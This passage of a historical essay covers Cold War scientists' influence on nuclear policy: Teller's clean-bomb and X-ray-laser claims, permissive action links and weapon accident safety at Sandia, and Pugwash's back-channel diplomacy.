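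### The clean bomb

An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Protests followed around the world, and by 1957 President Eisenhower was considering a halt to testing. Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, opposed a halt. On 24 June he brought Lawrence, Teller and the Livermore physicist Mark Mills to the White House.

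They told Eisenhower that they could already make hydrogen bombs with much less fallout, and that with several more years of tests they could make one with practically none. Such weapons, they argued, could spare millions of people downwind of the targets in a war, and stopping the tests would mean keeping the dirty bombs. Eisenhower was impressed. Two days later he told reporters that scientists had cut fallout by 96 per cent and wanted four or five more years to produce an absolutely clean bomb.

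The claim about what they had already achieved was broadly true. Most of the worst fallout comes from fission, and many hydrogen bombs got half or more of their energy from a uranium casing. Replacing the uranium with lead made the bomb cleaner but weaker. A bomb tested in 1956 had produced about 95 per cent of its energy by fusion.

The forecast was much more doubtful. Even a clean bomb would have an atomic trigger, and the neutrons from fusion make nearby soil and air radioactive. The armed forces also had little reason to accept a weaker bomb of the same weight. No absolutely clean bomb entered the arsenal. Eisenhower suspended testing in 1958, after he had gained his own scientific advisers, so the briefing at most delayed him.

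### The X-ray laser

Teller was still advising presidents a quarter of a century later. In September 1982 he told Ronald Reagan about a Livermore project to build a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Thin metal rods would surround a bomb in space. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, its energy would make the rods emit intense X-ray beams, each aimed at a Soviet missile. One bomb might shoot down many missiles, which would make defence cheaper than attack.

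Six months later, on 23 March 1983, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Reagan might well have given the speech without ever meeting Teller, who gets much of the credit and the blame. He had wanted a missile defence for years, the Joint Chiefs had encouraged him that February, and he hoped for a defence that didn't use nuclear weapons.

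Teller's influence is clearer in what officials believed afterwards. In December 1983 an underground test in Nevada seemed to show a strong beam. Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that the laser was ready for its engineering phase. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, who was advising on arms negotiations with Moscow, that a single device of a more advanced design, the size of an executive desk, might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its view.

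Roy Woodruff ran Livermore's weapons programme, which included the laser, and he supported the research. He knew that nobody had built anything like what Teller described, and that the physics was far from settled. He drafted a correction after each of Teller's two letters, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, declined to send either one. Woodruff told some officials of his doubts in person, but Teller's written claims went uncorrected. Woodruff resigned his post in protest in October 1985.

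By then, physicists at Los Alamos had questioned the measurements. They argued that traces of oxygen in the instruments' beryllium mirrors made the mirrors glow when X-rays struck them, so the beam looked brighter than it was. A test with better instruments in December 1985 found a much weaker beam. Even a bright beam could not have travelled far through air, because air absorbs X-rays. If the Soviet Union built rockets that burned out faster, they could finish their powered flight before the laser could reach them.

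Livermore moved Woodruff to a small office and gave him little to do. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and it succeeded enough that Livermore gave him a senior post again, working on verifying arms treaties. He later moved to Los Alamos. His letters became public in 1987, two years after he had given up the job where he could have done the most to correct the record.

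### What the reviewers found

Congress received an early warning in 1984, when its Office of Technology Assessment published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had seen the classified work. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused after outside experts supported it.

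The General Accounting Office, which investigated Woodruff's complaint for Congress in 1988, judged Teller less harshly. It noted that others at Livermore, including Woodruff, had also made optimistic statements about the laser. Those statements do reflect the general mood there, but they do not excuse Teller for telling an arms negotiator about a desk-sized weapon that existed only as an idea.

The most thorough technical review came from the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body. Its panel, led by Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, had access to secret results and published *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* in 1987. The panel found that most of the crucial components of laser and particle-beam weapons needed to improve by factors of a hundred or more. It estimated that learning whether such weapons could work and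 survive an attack would take at least a decade of intensive research. Scientists had yet to confirm many of the basic physical ideas behind the X-ray laser. SDI's managers called the study too pessimistic, and it did not cover the programme's interceptor rockets. But the government ended the X-ray laser project in 1992, and by 1993 it had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying a beam weapon.

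### Picking an expert

When experts disagree, an official can choose the one who supports what he already wants to do and still honestly say that he took scientific advice. This had limited importance in 1949 because the two sides were close on the physics. The GAC and Strauss both gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, though Strauss thought two might be enough. All five AEC commissioners agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build one too. The two sides disagreed mainly about Stalin and war, and Truman had no special reason to defer to physicists on either. Lawrence and Teller were useful to Truman's side mainly because their support meant nobody could say that Truman was overruling science.

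Eisenhower was in a worse position one day in 1957, when he needed to know whether a clean bomb was possible and Strauss chose which physicists the president heard from.

By the 1980s the dispute was over what the instruments had recorded in a secret test, which almost nobody outside the weapons laboratories could check. An official who hoped for a missile defence could consult an eager and famous physicist, and had no reason to seek out Woodruff. Batzel's refusal to send the letters made it less likely that such an official would come across Woodruff by chance.

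Los Alamos scientists corrected the error. They had the clearances to see the data and a motive to doubt their rival laboratory. Teller had wanted a second laboratory because he thought competition would produce better weapons, and in this case competition also exposed a bad measurement.

### Did Star Wars press Moscow to negotiate?

Advocates have replied that SDI achieved its purpose without ever shooting anything down. They argue that the Soviet economy was already struggling and could not win a contest in computers and electronics. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in late 1983 and returned in 1985 to talks that also covered weapons in space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered enormous cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. In the advocates' view, he would hardly have offered so much to limit a programme he thought was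 worthless.

But Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement, so in the short run SDI was an obstacle to a deal. Gorbachev later stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for removing medium-range missiles. That made possible a treaty to remove them, which the two leaders signed in December 1987 with SDI still under way. Gorbachev had other reasons to want cuts, including a collapse in oil prices and a military budget he could not afford, and his own scientists had told him that he could counter SDI cheaply. The programme probably helped to bring Soviet negotiators back to arms talks in 1985, but it is much harder to show that it won the concessions they made later.

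Even if SDI worked as a bluff, that would not justify what Teller told his own government. Bluffing Moscow did not require misleading Nitze, who needed to know what the laser was really worth before advising on what to trade for it.

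## Making weapons safer: locks and accident protection

Teller and his critics argued about which weapons the United States should have. Another group of scientists and engineers, many of them at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, left that question to others and worked on keeping the existing weapons from going off by accident or being set off by someone without authority.

Nuclear weapons had to be made safer because they were not going away. International control had failed, and Truman had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Disarmament was a distant prospect at best, and until then bombers could catch fire with weapons aboard. A single bomb could destroy a city, and an accidental explosion might also be mistaken for an attack and start a war. Safety work had a political advantage too. A general who wanted more bombs and a physicist who wanted none could agree that no bomb should go off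 by accident, so engineers could ask for better switches without first settling how to deal with Stalin.

According to Bruce Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), one official list showed that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents, including 32 serious accidents, between 1950 and 1968. Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton.

### Always and never

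A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders it and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict because most safeguards against an unwanted explosion add a condition that the weapon must meet before it works, and in a war that condition might not be met.

Suppose 1,000 missiles will launch only after their crews receive a code from headquarters. In peacetime, this stops a crew that goes mad from launching its missiles. But if an attack cuts off one crew in ten, 100 missiles can't be launched when the president orders it. Planners will worry more about the 100 missiles than the mad crew if they expect war, and less if they don't.

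In the 1950s and 1960s, American war planners gave "always" much more weight, according to an article by the journalist Eric Schlosser, republished by Common Dreams (2014). President Eisenhower secretly allowed about half a dozen senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him when their forces were under attack and there was no time or means to reach him. He told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was "very fearful of having written papers on this matter".

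### From RAND to the NATO bases

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied the problem for the Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. He later recalled, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

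The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons reached the president through Congress. Late in 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, as a consultant. American law required the United States to keep possession of its weapons, but the visitors found allied troops guarding, moving and handling them. Agnew later said he "nearly wet his pants" when he saw German pilots sitting in German aircraft loaded with American atomic bombs, and only one American sentry with a rifle to stop them from taking off.

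Agnew suggested an electronic device that Americans would control, in case someone seized a weapon or a group of colonels revolted. Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, credited him with the idea at a secret meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). The committee recommended such devices in a report to the new president, John F. Kennedy, early in 1961, and the laboratories began work on them.

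Kennedy was already uneasy because he had just learned what Eisenhower had let his commanders do. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, published as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had sent him a memorandum a week earlier that separated four things a lock might do:

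1. stop one deranged person from setting off a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control it;
3. stop American or allied troops from using it without orders in a crisis or a battle;
4. make it useless to a group or a foreign power that captured it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions partly met the first aim. The fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. He set out five programmes, ranging from $2.9 million for the most dangerous weapons to $23.4 million for everything in the European theatre, and Kennedy chose the largest.

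### How the locks work

The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), is a coded switch that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right number, so a soldier can have a bomb without being able to use it. The first PALs had four-digit codes split between two people. They could stop a lone madman but would only have delayed a skilled thief. Some later versions have six-digit codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

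Wiesner assured Kennedy that officers at any level of command could hold the number that unlocked a weapon. If necessary, the president could even release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before. This flexibility answered much of the military's objection, but it also meant that anyone nearby might still be able to use a weapon fitted with a lock.

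### Who resisted, and why

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs saw no need for changes. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, told Holifield's committee in 1962 that the locks were useful in some areas. But he warned that a hastily developed lock could in effect disarm American troops if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The commanders preferred to rely on discipline, psychological screening, and a rule that nobody could be alone with a weapon.

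For years the Air Force and the Navy kept locks off the weapons that only they held. One Air Force general thought that saboteurs who understood the locks might use them to disable the whole force of Minutemen, the main American land-based missile. Locks were a particular problem for the Navy's submarines, because it is hard to get a code to a crew deep under water. There was also some pride involved, and when the locks finally came, the Air Force took them as an insult to its people.

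Holifield's committee sided with the services on weapons held only by American forces. Holifield complained to Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated" by including weapons on American ships. The congressmen had wanted protection from unreliable allies, while Wiesner had wanted locks to restrain American troops as well.

In March 1963 the government gave the NATO programme its highest priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. That August officials put off deciding about Minuteman until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

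### Were the launch codes all zeros?

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally seen to it that the Minuteman missiles had locks. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described telling him that the locks had been installed, but that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and bombers, had set every code to eight zeros. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, and his checklist required him to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero.

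Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. One in force in 1973 showed the panel set to eight zeros and described this as the normal setting. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the Command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, and after that crews could get the code only with an order to fire. The Air Force may not have counted a row of zeros as a code. But the official history confirms Blair's main point, that until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to launch. That didn't violate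 Kennedy's 1962 order, which covered only NATO weapons.

Blair has also given two accounts of why this changed. In 2004 he said he had pressed the Air Force to activate the locks after leaving it in 1974, and that it did so in 1977, the same year he published an article urging it to. In 2015 he said the Strategic Air Command had wanted to save money by using fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep on duty, and the command needed a real lock to make up for having only one person awake. The official history supports the second account, so Blair's campaign may have had little to do with the change.

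### Three accidents

Locks are meant to stop people from using a weapon without permission. They do little to protect against crashes and fires, so engineers needed other safeguards for those.

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out the first bomb's safety pins. As the bomb fell, its parachute opened and it went through nearly all the steps of a real attack. It did not explode because the crew had left a switch on "safe". Sandia's engineers concluded that this switch alone had prevented a major catastrophe, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

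In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. One of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell into the sea, and the navy took almost three months to recover it. The conventional explosives in two others exploded on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosives in all four of its bombs went off, again spreading plutonium. After Thule the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, which did more to prevent such crashes than any change to the bombs could have.

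### One-point safety and the limits of 1968

The conventional explosives in six bombs had gone off at Palomares and Thule without a nuclear explosion, and the bombs' designers deserve some of the credit. A modern bomb works only if its explosives squeeze the metal core evenly. A bullet or a crash is likely to set them off at one point, which should push the core out of shape before a chain reaction can get far. A design is one-point safe if a detonation at any one point in the explosives has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion bigger than four pounds of TNT.

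In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits that also covered electrical faults. For each weapon, the chance of a nuclear explosion had to be below one in a million in an accident, and below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal storage and handling.

Engineers had tried before to decide how much risk was acceptable. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Martin Hellman explains that the report suggested accidental explosions should kill no more Americans in an average year than hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did, though he says he does not necessarily agree. The 1968 limits were easier to use because they applied to individual weapons rather than to a year's deaths.

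The United States had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. For a stockpile of that size, a risk of one in a billion per weapon adds up to about one chance in 33,000 of an explosion in normal conditions over the life of the stockpile. The table shows how the risk grows with repeated accidents, assuming that each is independent and involves one weapon. The last row treats every weapon on the official list as though it had been in a real accident, which is far too pessimistic, since most of the incidents were minor.

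| Weapons in accidents | Chance of at least one nuclear explosion if each weapon meets the limit | Chance if the true risk is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 32 | about 1 in 31,000 | about 3% |
| 1,200 | about 1 in 830 | about 70% |

It is very hard to tell from past accidents whether a weapon meets the one-in-a-million limit. If each of the 32 serious accidents had carried a one in twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, 50,000 times the limit, the country would still have had about one chance in five of getting through them all without one. Being 95 per cent confident from the accident record alone that the limit was met would require about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. So the engineers had to show how each part would behave in a fire or a crash, and officials who disliked their conclusions could point out that no accident had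 yet caused a nuclear explosion. William Stevens, a senior safety official at Sandia, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Peurifoy and the older bombs

Robert Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, thought that many older bombs did not come close to meeting the 1968 limits. A fire could melt insulation and connect wires that were meant to stay apart, and stray current might then reach the detonators. His group put a strong barrier between the detonators and any source of power. The barrier would open only to a signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce. They also added a part that would fail early in a fire, so that the bomb would be disabled before the barrier gave way.

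New designs could include this protection from the start, so the dispute was over weapons already in service. In 1974 Peurifoy got Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, to sign a letter telling the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. Stevens wrote that the Pentagon and the AEC answered with "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, some were furious because they took it as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

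The officials had some reason to hesitate. Modifying thousands of bombs would take money and factory time that the services wanted for new weapons, and no bomb had ever exploded this way, though that did not mean none would. In 1980 a maintenance worker at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured a fuel tank. The missile blew up and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.

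Peurifoy was still arguing about some of the same weapons at the end of the decade, especially the short-range attack missile (SRAM) that bombers carried on alert. Senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which by then ran the laboratories, kept avoiding questions about its safety. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress, and in 1990 the Washington Post published the story. By the end of that year, sixteen years after the Fowler letter, Defence Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile onto alert bombers in peacetime.

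### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee wanted its own opinion, so it asked three senior physicists. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the group. The other members were Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster, who had once run the Livermore laboratory. Foster had also been a consultant to Holifield's committee in 1960, when it asked him and Agnew to look into locks.

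Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) wrote in the panel's December report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, that several weapons had raised concern about accidents that could spread dangerous amounts of plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers had been saying this for years, but now three eminent outsiders were telling a committee that controlled money.

Even so, officials could find reassurance in it. The following June, when the Earl of Arran, a British defence minister, was questioned about Britain's new Trident warheads, which drew on American technology, he told the House of Lords that all three members of the panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard (1991)). He did not mention that a stockpile can be safe enough that nobody need panic and still contain a missile that should not sit on a runway.

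By 1995 the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons in question, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The end of the Cold War accounted for much of this. President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991. The SRAMs would have been unloaded then anyway, so Cheney's ban took them off the bombers little more than a year early.

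### Was this the insiders' clearest success?

The NATO locks are perhaps the best example so far of a scientist's advice changing policy. Agnew had the idea, powerful congressmen took it to Kennedy, who was then a new president, and he ordered the locks within about eighteen months, against the advice of his senior officers. Kennedy would have worried about the weapons in Europe anyway, and Sandia's safety staff recommended coded controls in October 1961, so someone else might eventually have got locks installed. But with the military opposed, it would probably have taken years longer.

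The record is much weaker for safety measures that implied Americans might make mistakes. Minuteman crews had no working lock until 1977, and Peurifoy needed help from a senator and a newspaper to get a dangerous missile off the bombers. Sandia's engineers sometimes hurt their own case. They once described sensors to Air Force officers as "goofproofers", and the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

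Still, the advocates suffered little for their persistence. Agnew went on to direct Los Alamos, and Peurifoy became a vice-president at Sandia. Richard Shay, an AEC official who insisted that the Navy do more to prevent an unauthorised launch of its Polaris missiles, got a pay rise for it. Everyone knew these men wanted the weapons to work, which made them harder to dismiss as opponents of the bomb.

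Critics of the bomb could object that a safer weapon is easier to keep and to deploy. The NATO locks are some evidence for this. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to allied forces, but in the spring of 1962, with the locks on the way, he decided to start again, as officials explained in the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). The United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe when he took office and about 7,000 by the end of the decade.

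Refusing to design locks might not have kept the number of weapons down. Eisenhower had sent thousands of weapons to Europe with hardly any locks, and the allies wanted more. Without Agnew's device, Kennedy might have kept his halt for a while, but the weapons already there would have stayed mostly unlocked. The locks probably made it easier to add weapons but also made each one less likely to start a war by itself, and the second effect seems more important.

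Locks also cannot stop a president from ordering an attack by mistake, however well they are engineered, because they only stop officers from acting without the president's authority. In 1979 a forgotten training tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system, and command centres began preparing for war. If the president had believed the attack was real and ordered retaliation, the locks would not have prevented it.

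## Talking across the Cold War divide: Pugwash

The engineers who designed the locks stayed in weapons work to make it less dangerous, but Joseph Rotblat quit. A Polish physicist, he had followed his British mentor, James Chadwick, to Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, so he no longer had a reason to be there. By his own account four decades later, he had also heard General Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Russians.

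When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers showed Chadwick a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy, according to the blog post *Rotblat* (2009). They let Rotblat go but told him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey. In an obituary, *Retrospective*, Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

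The case for refusal is that nobody should go on building a weapon once his reason for building it is gone, and that if enough people refuse, nobody can build it. Rotblat left the bomb project for the first reason. His departure had no effect on the bomb, because the project could easily spare one physicist, and his example could not make his colleagues question their own work when they didn't know why he had gone. He became far more influential later, when he brought scientists from rival countries together.

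### From the manifesto to the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. It had eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates. Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the world in "universal peril". It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference".

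Russell was a firm anti-communist, but he organised the conference mainly with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the openly communist French physicist who had frustrated Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939. Both men knew prominent Soviet scientists, which helped bring some of them to the meeting. Rotblat (2001) recalled that such communication had been impossible until Stalin died in 1953.

The organisers wrote to rich people in several countries asking for money and got mostly small gifts and refusals. Then the shipowner Aristotle Onassis and the businessman Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay for a conference if he could choose the place. The scientists took Eaton's offer and met in July 1957 in Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he had a lodge. Twenty-two scientists attended, including four from the Soviet Union, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse,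 2020).

### Why meet privately?

Diplomats already met, but a diplomat who suggests a concession has more or less made an offer. A professor can suggest the same thing informally, and if his government dislikes it, officials can say that he spoke only for himself. If the idea holds up in discussion, he can take it home to policymakers. Specialists now call such unofficial talks Track II diplomacy and official talks Track I.

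Scientists on both sides also shared a technical language. If an American said that an instrument could distinguish a bomb from an earthquake, a Soviet physicist could ask how it worked and judge the answer without having to trust the American government.

The founders also made a larger claim, that scientists could put their national loyalties aside for a few days. The historians Kraft and Sachse call this a useful myth. Delegates argued along national lines all the time, especially during crises, but the idea of a scientific community gave them a reason to keep coming back.

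### Who could come, and on what terms

A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite. At first it consisted of Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report. Pugwash had no formal members, and someone who came one year might not be invited the next. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended, very few of them women.

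Delegates were supposed to speak as individuals. They circulated papers in advance, argued about them for three to five days, and agreed not to attribute anyone's remarks outside the meetings. The committee set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged picnics and concerts, because people often talked more freely there.

Governments still influenced who came. NATO travel restrictions kept East German scientists out of the 1962 London conference, and China sent nobody between 1960 and 1985. In the early 1960s the committee came to find Russell, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling troublesome. It also distanced itself from Eaton, whose friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become an embarrassment. Giving up his money hurt Pugwash financially. The American group's income in 1964 was only $21,000, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky,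 2019).

### Sealed boxes for a test ban

Official talks on ending nuclear tests had stalled over underground explosions, which distant instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Soviet scientists developed a possible solution at a Pugwash meeting in 1962. Each country would accept sealed boxes of seismic instruments on its territory. The boxes would record tremors automatically, so no foreigners would have to live beside them.

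Khrushchev took up the idea that December, when he wrote to President Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

The scientists probably changed what Khrushchev offered, and his offer may have helped keep the talks going. British Pugwash credits the meeting with influencing the treaty of August 1963, but this is doubtful. The two governments reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban, so the treaty did not need seismic stations to detect them.

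### Persuading Soviet scientists that defence was dangerous

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each superpower agreed not to defend its whole territory against missiles. Such a limit sounds wrong at first, because shooting down a missile seems purely defensive.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. If its rival attacks with everything, 800 warheads get through, so the defence hardly helps. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has only 200 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. In a crisis, the country with the defence might be tempted to attack, and the rival, knowing this, might decide to go first. The rival could instead build enough warheads to overwhelm the defence, which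 usually costs less than building the defence did. So the defence makes a crisis more dangerous and speeds up the arms race.

American scientists had worked this out at home and took it to Pugwash. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but had become much more sympathetic later that year, after several smaller meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after those meetings thought the meetings had caused the change. Some of this persuasion took place in a Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash and met separately.

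The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), made the strongest case that this mattered. The Soviet scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, and to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. They adopted the American argument when few of their countrymen had heard it. Soviet leaders later began to use it in public and with American officials. Evangelista thinks none of the leaders' other reasons for limiting missile defence was decisive.

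Rani, a researcher supported by the Forethought Foundation, tested his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. She found strong evidence that the meetings persuaded Soviet scientists, but only weak evidence that those scientists persuaded their leaders. Very little record exists of what the scientists told Brezhnev or Kosygin. The leaders could also have heard the scientists' argument from American officials, and they might have repeated it only because it was convenient in negotiations with Americans.

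Brezhnev and Kosygin also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and they may have concluded by then that missile defence wouldn't work. In that case they would have given up almost nothing by limiting it, regardless of Pugwash. The timing partly supports this view, since Kosygin was still rejecting limits when President Johnson raised them in June 1967, three years after Millionshchikov had changed his mind.

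Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' advice was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed anyway. A commenter pointed out that this seemed inconsistent with her description of the treaty as a big win for Track II diplomacy. Even a moderate chance of having changed a superpower's decision is remarkable for a group with so little money. It is less impressive if the treaty did little, and Rani doubts that it slowed the arms race much, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. She thinks it helped mainly by improving relations and making later agreements easier.

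### Kissinger's messengers to Hanoi

Pugwash also gave the American government a way to reach the North Vietnamese government while bombing the country. In June 1967 a small Pugwash group met in Paris to discuss the Vietnam War. The group included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and State Department consultant, and Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist. Marcovich had a friend, Raymond Aubrac, at whose house the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh had stayed in 1946.

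The two Frenchmen went to Hanoi in July and saw Ho and his prime minister. They reported that talks could begin if the bombing stopped, and that Washington would not have to announce the halt. Through Kissinger, the Johnson administration sent back an offer to stop bombing if this would lead promptly to productive talks. But American aircraft attacked targets around Hanoi just as the offer was going out. North Vietnam refused to let the two men return, and by late October the exchange had ended.

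Official talks opened in Paris the following May, after Johnson had unilaterally cut back the bombing. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during the Vietnam War but also stresses their limits. In this case they got a serious message to the right people within weeks, but they could not make either government accept the other's terms, or even get the bombing paused while the message was on its way.

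### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s the argument over a test ban returned to seismic stations. Reagan's officials opposed a complete ban, partly because they said they could not be sure of catching Soviet cheating. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American seismologists would set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and the two sides would also put stations near the American site in Nevada. The agreement came out of a Moscow workshop that Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, had organised with Frank von Hippel, who co-wrote *Advice and Dissent*. By July the Americans were recording in Kazakhstan.

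Velikhov had attended Pugwash conferences, but this was not a Pugwash project. It is the most direct of these three successes because the scientists needed Gorbachev's government to let them in, rather than a negotiator to adopt their idea. Once it had let them in, American officials could no longer say that Moscow would never do so. Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree, since the stations drew attention to his halt in testing, but he still needed American seismologists who were willing to come and work beside his test site.

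It did not bring about a test ban. Reagan kept testing, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet explosions. But in 1988 the two governments measured each other's tests on site, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

According to the literature review that Karnofsky summarised, Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, including Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was in a position to know, but he was talking to the man who had run Pugwash for years and may have overstated their influence out of courtesy.

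### What the archives contain

Some American critics thought Pugwash was a communist front, and a Senate subcommittee published a hostile study of it in 1961. The critics were right that Moscow hoped to use Pugwash. Soviet officials chose delegates they considered reliable, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards.

But the Soviet government was less united about Pugwash than the group's critics supposed. In a commentary in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), Evangelista reports finding in the Moscow archives that the Foreign Ministry at first preferred more openly pro-communist organisations. Szilard's petition had never reached Truman, but he wrote to Khrushchev, met him and convinced him that Pugwash was worth supporting, and Khrushchev overruled the ministry. On missile defence, too, the Americans did most of the persuading, which would be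 surprising if Pugwash were a Soviet front.

Documents showing that a Pugwash conversation changed a decision are much harder to find. Evangelista was already saying in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), he explains that he found Millionshchikov's 1972 report on Pugwash especially valuable. But Millionshchikov was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group, so he had good reason to make it sound influential.

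The scientists' own habits make the problem worse, because they avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, both to protect confidences and because they knew spies were interested. Rotblat himself made a fairly modest claim in *The impact of Pugwash*, telling his interviewer, Spencer, that at first the meetings had mostly educated the Soviet and American scientists who came, and that the effects sometimes took a long time to appear. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who edited a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". That seems fair for its whole history, although Pugwash may have mattered a great deal in the late 1960s.

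### The price of being close to officials

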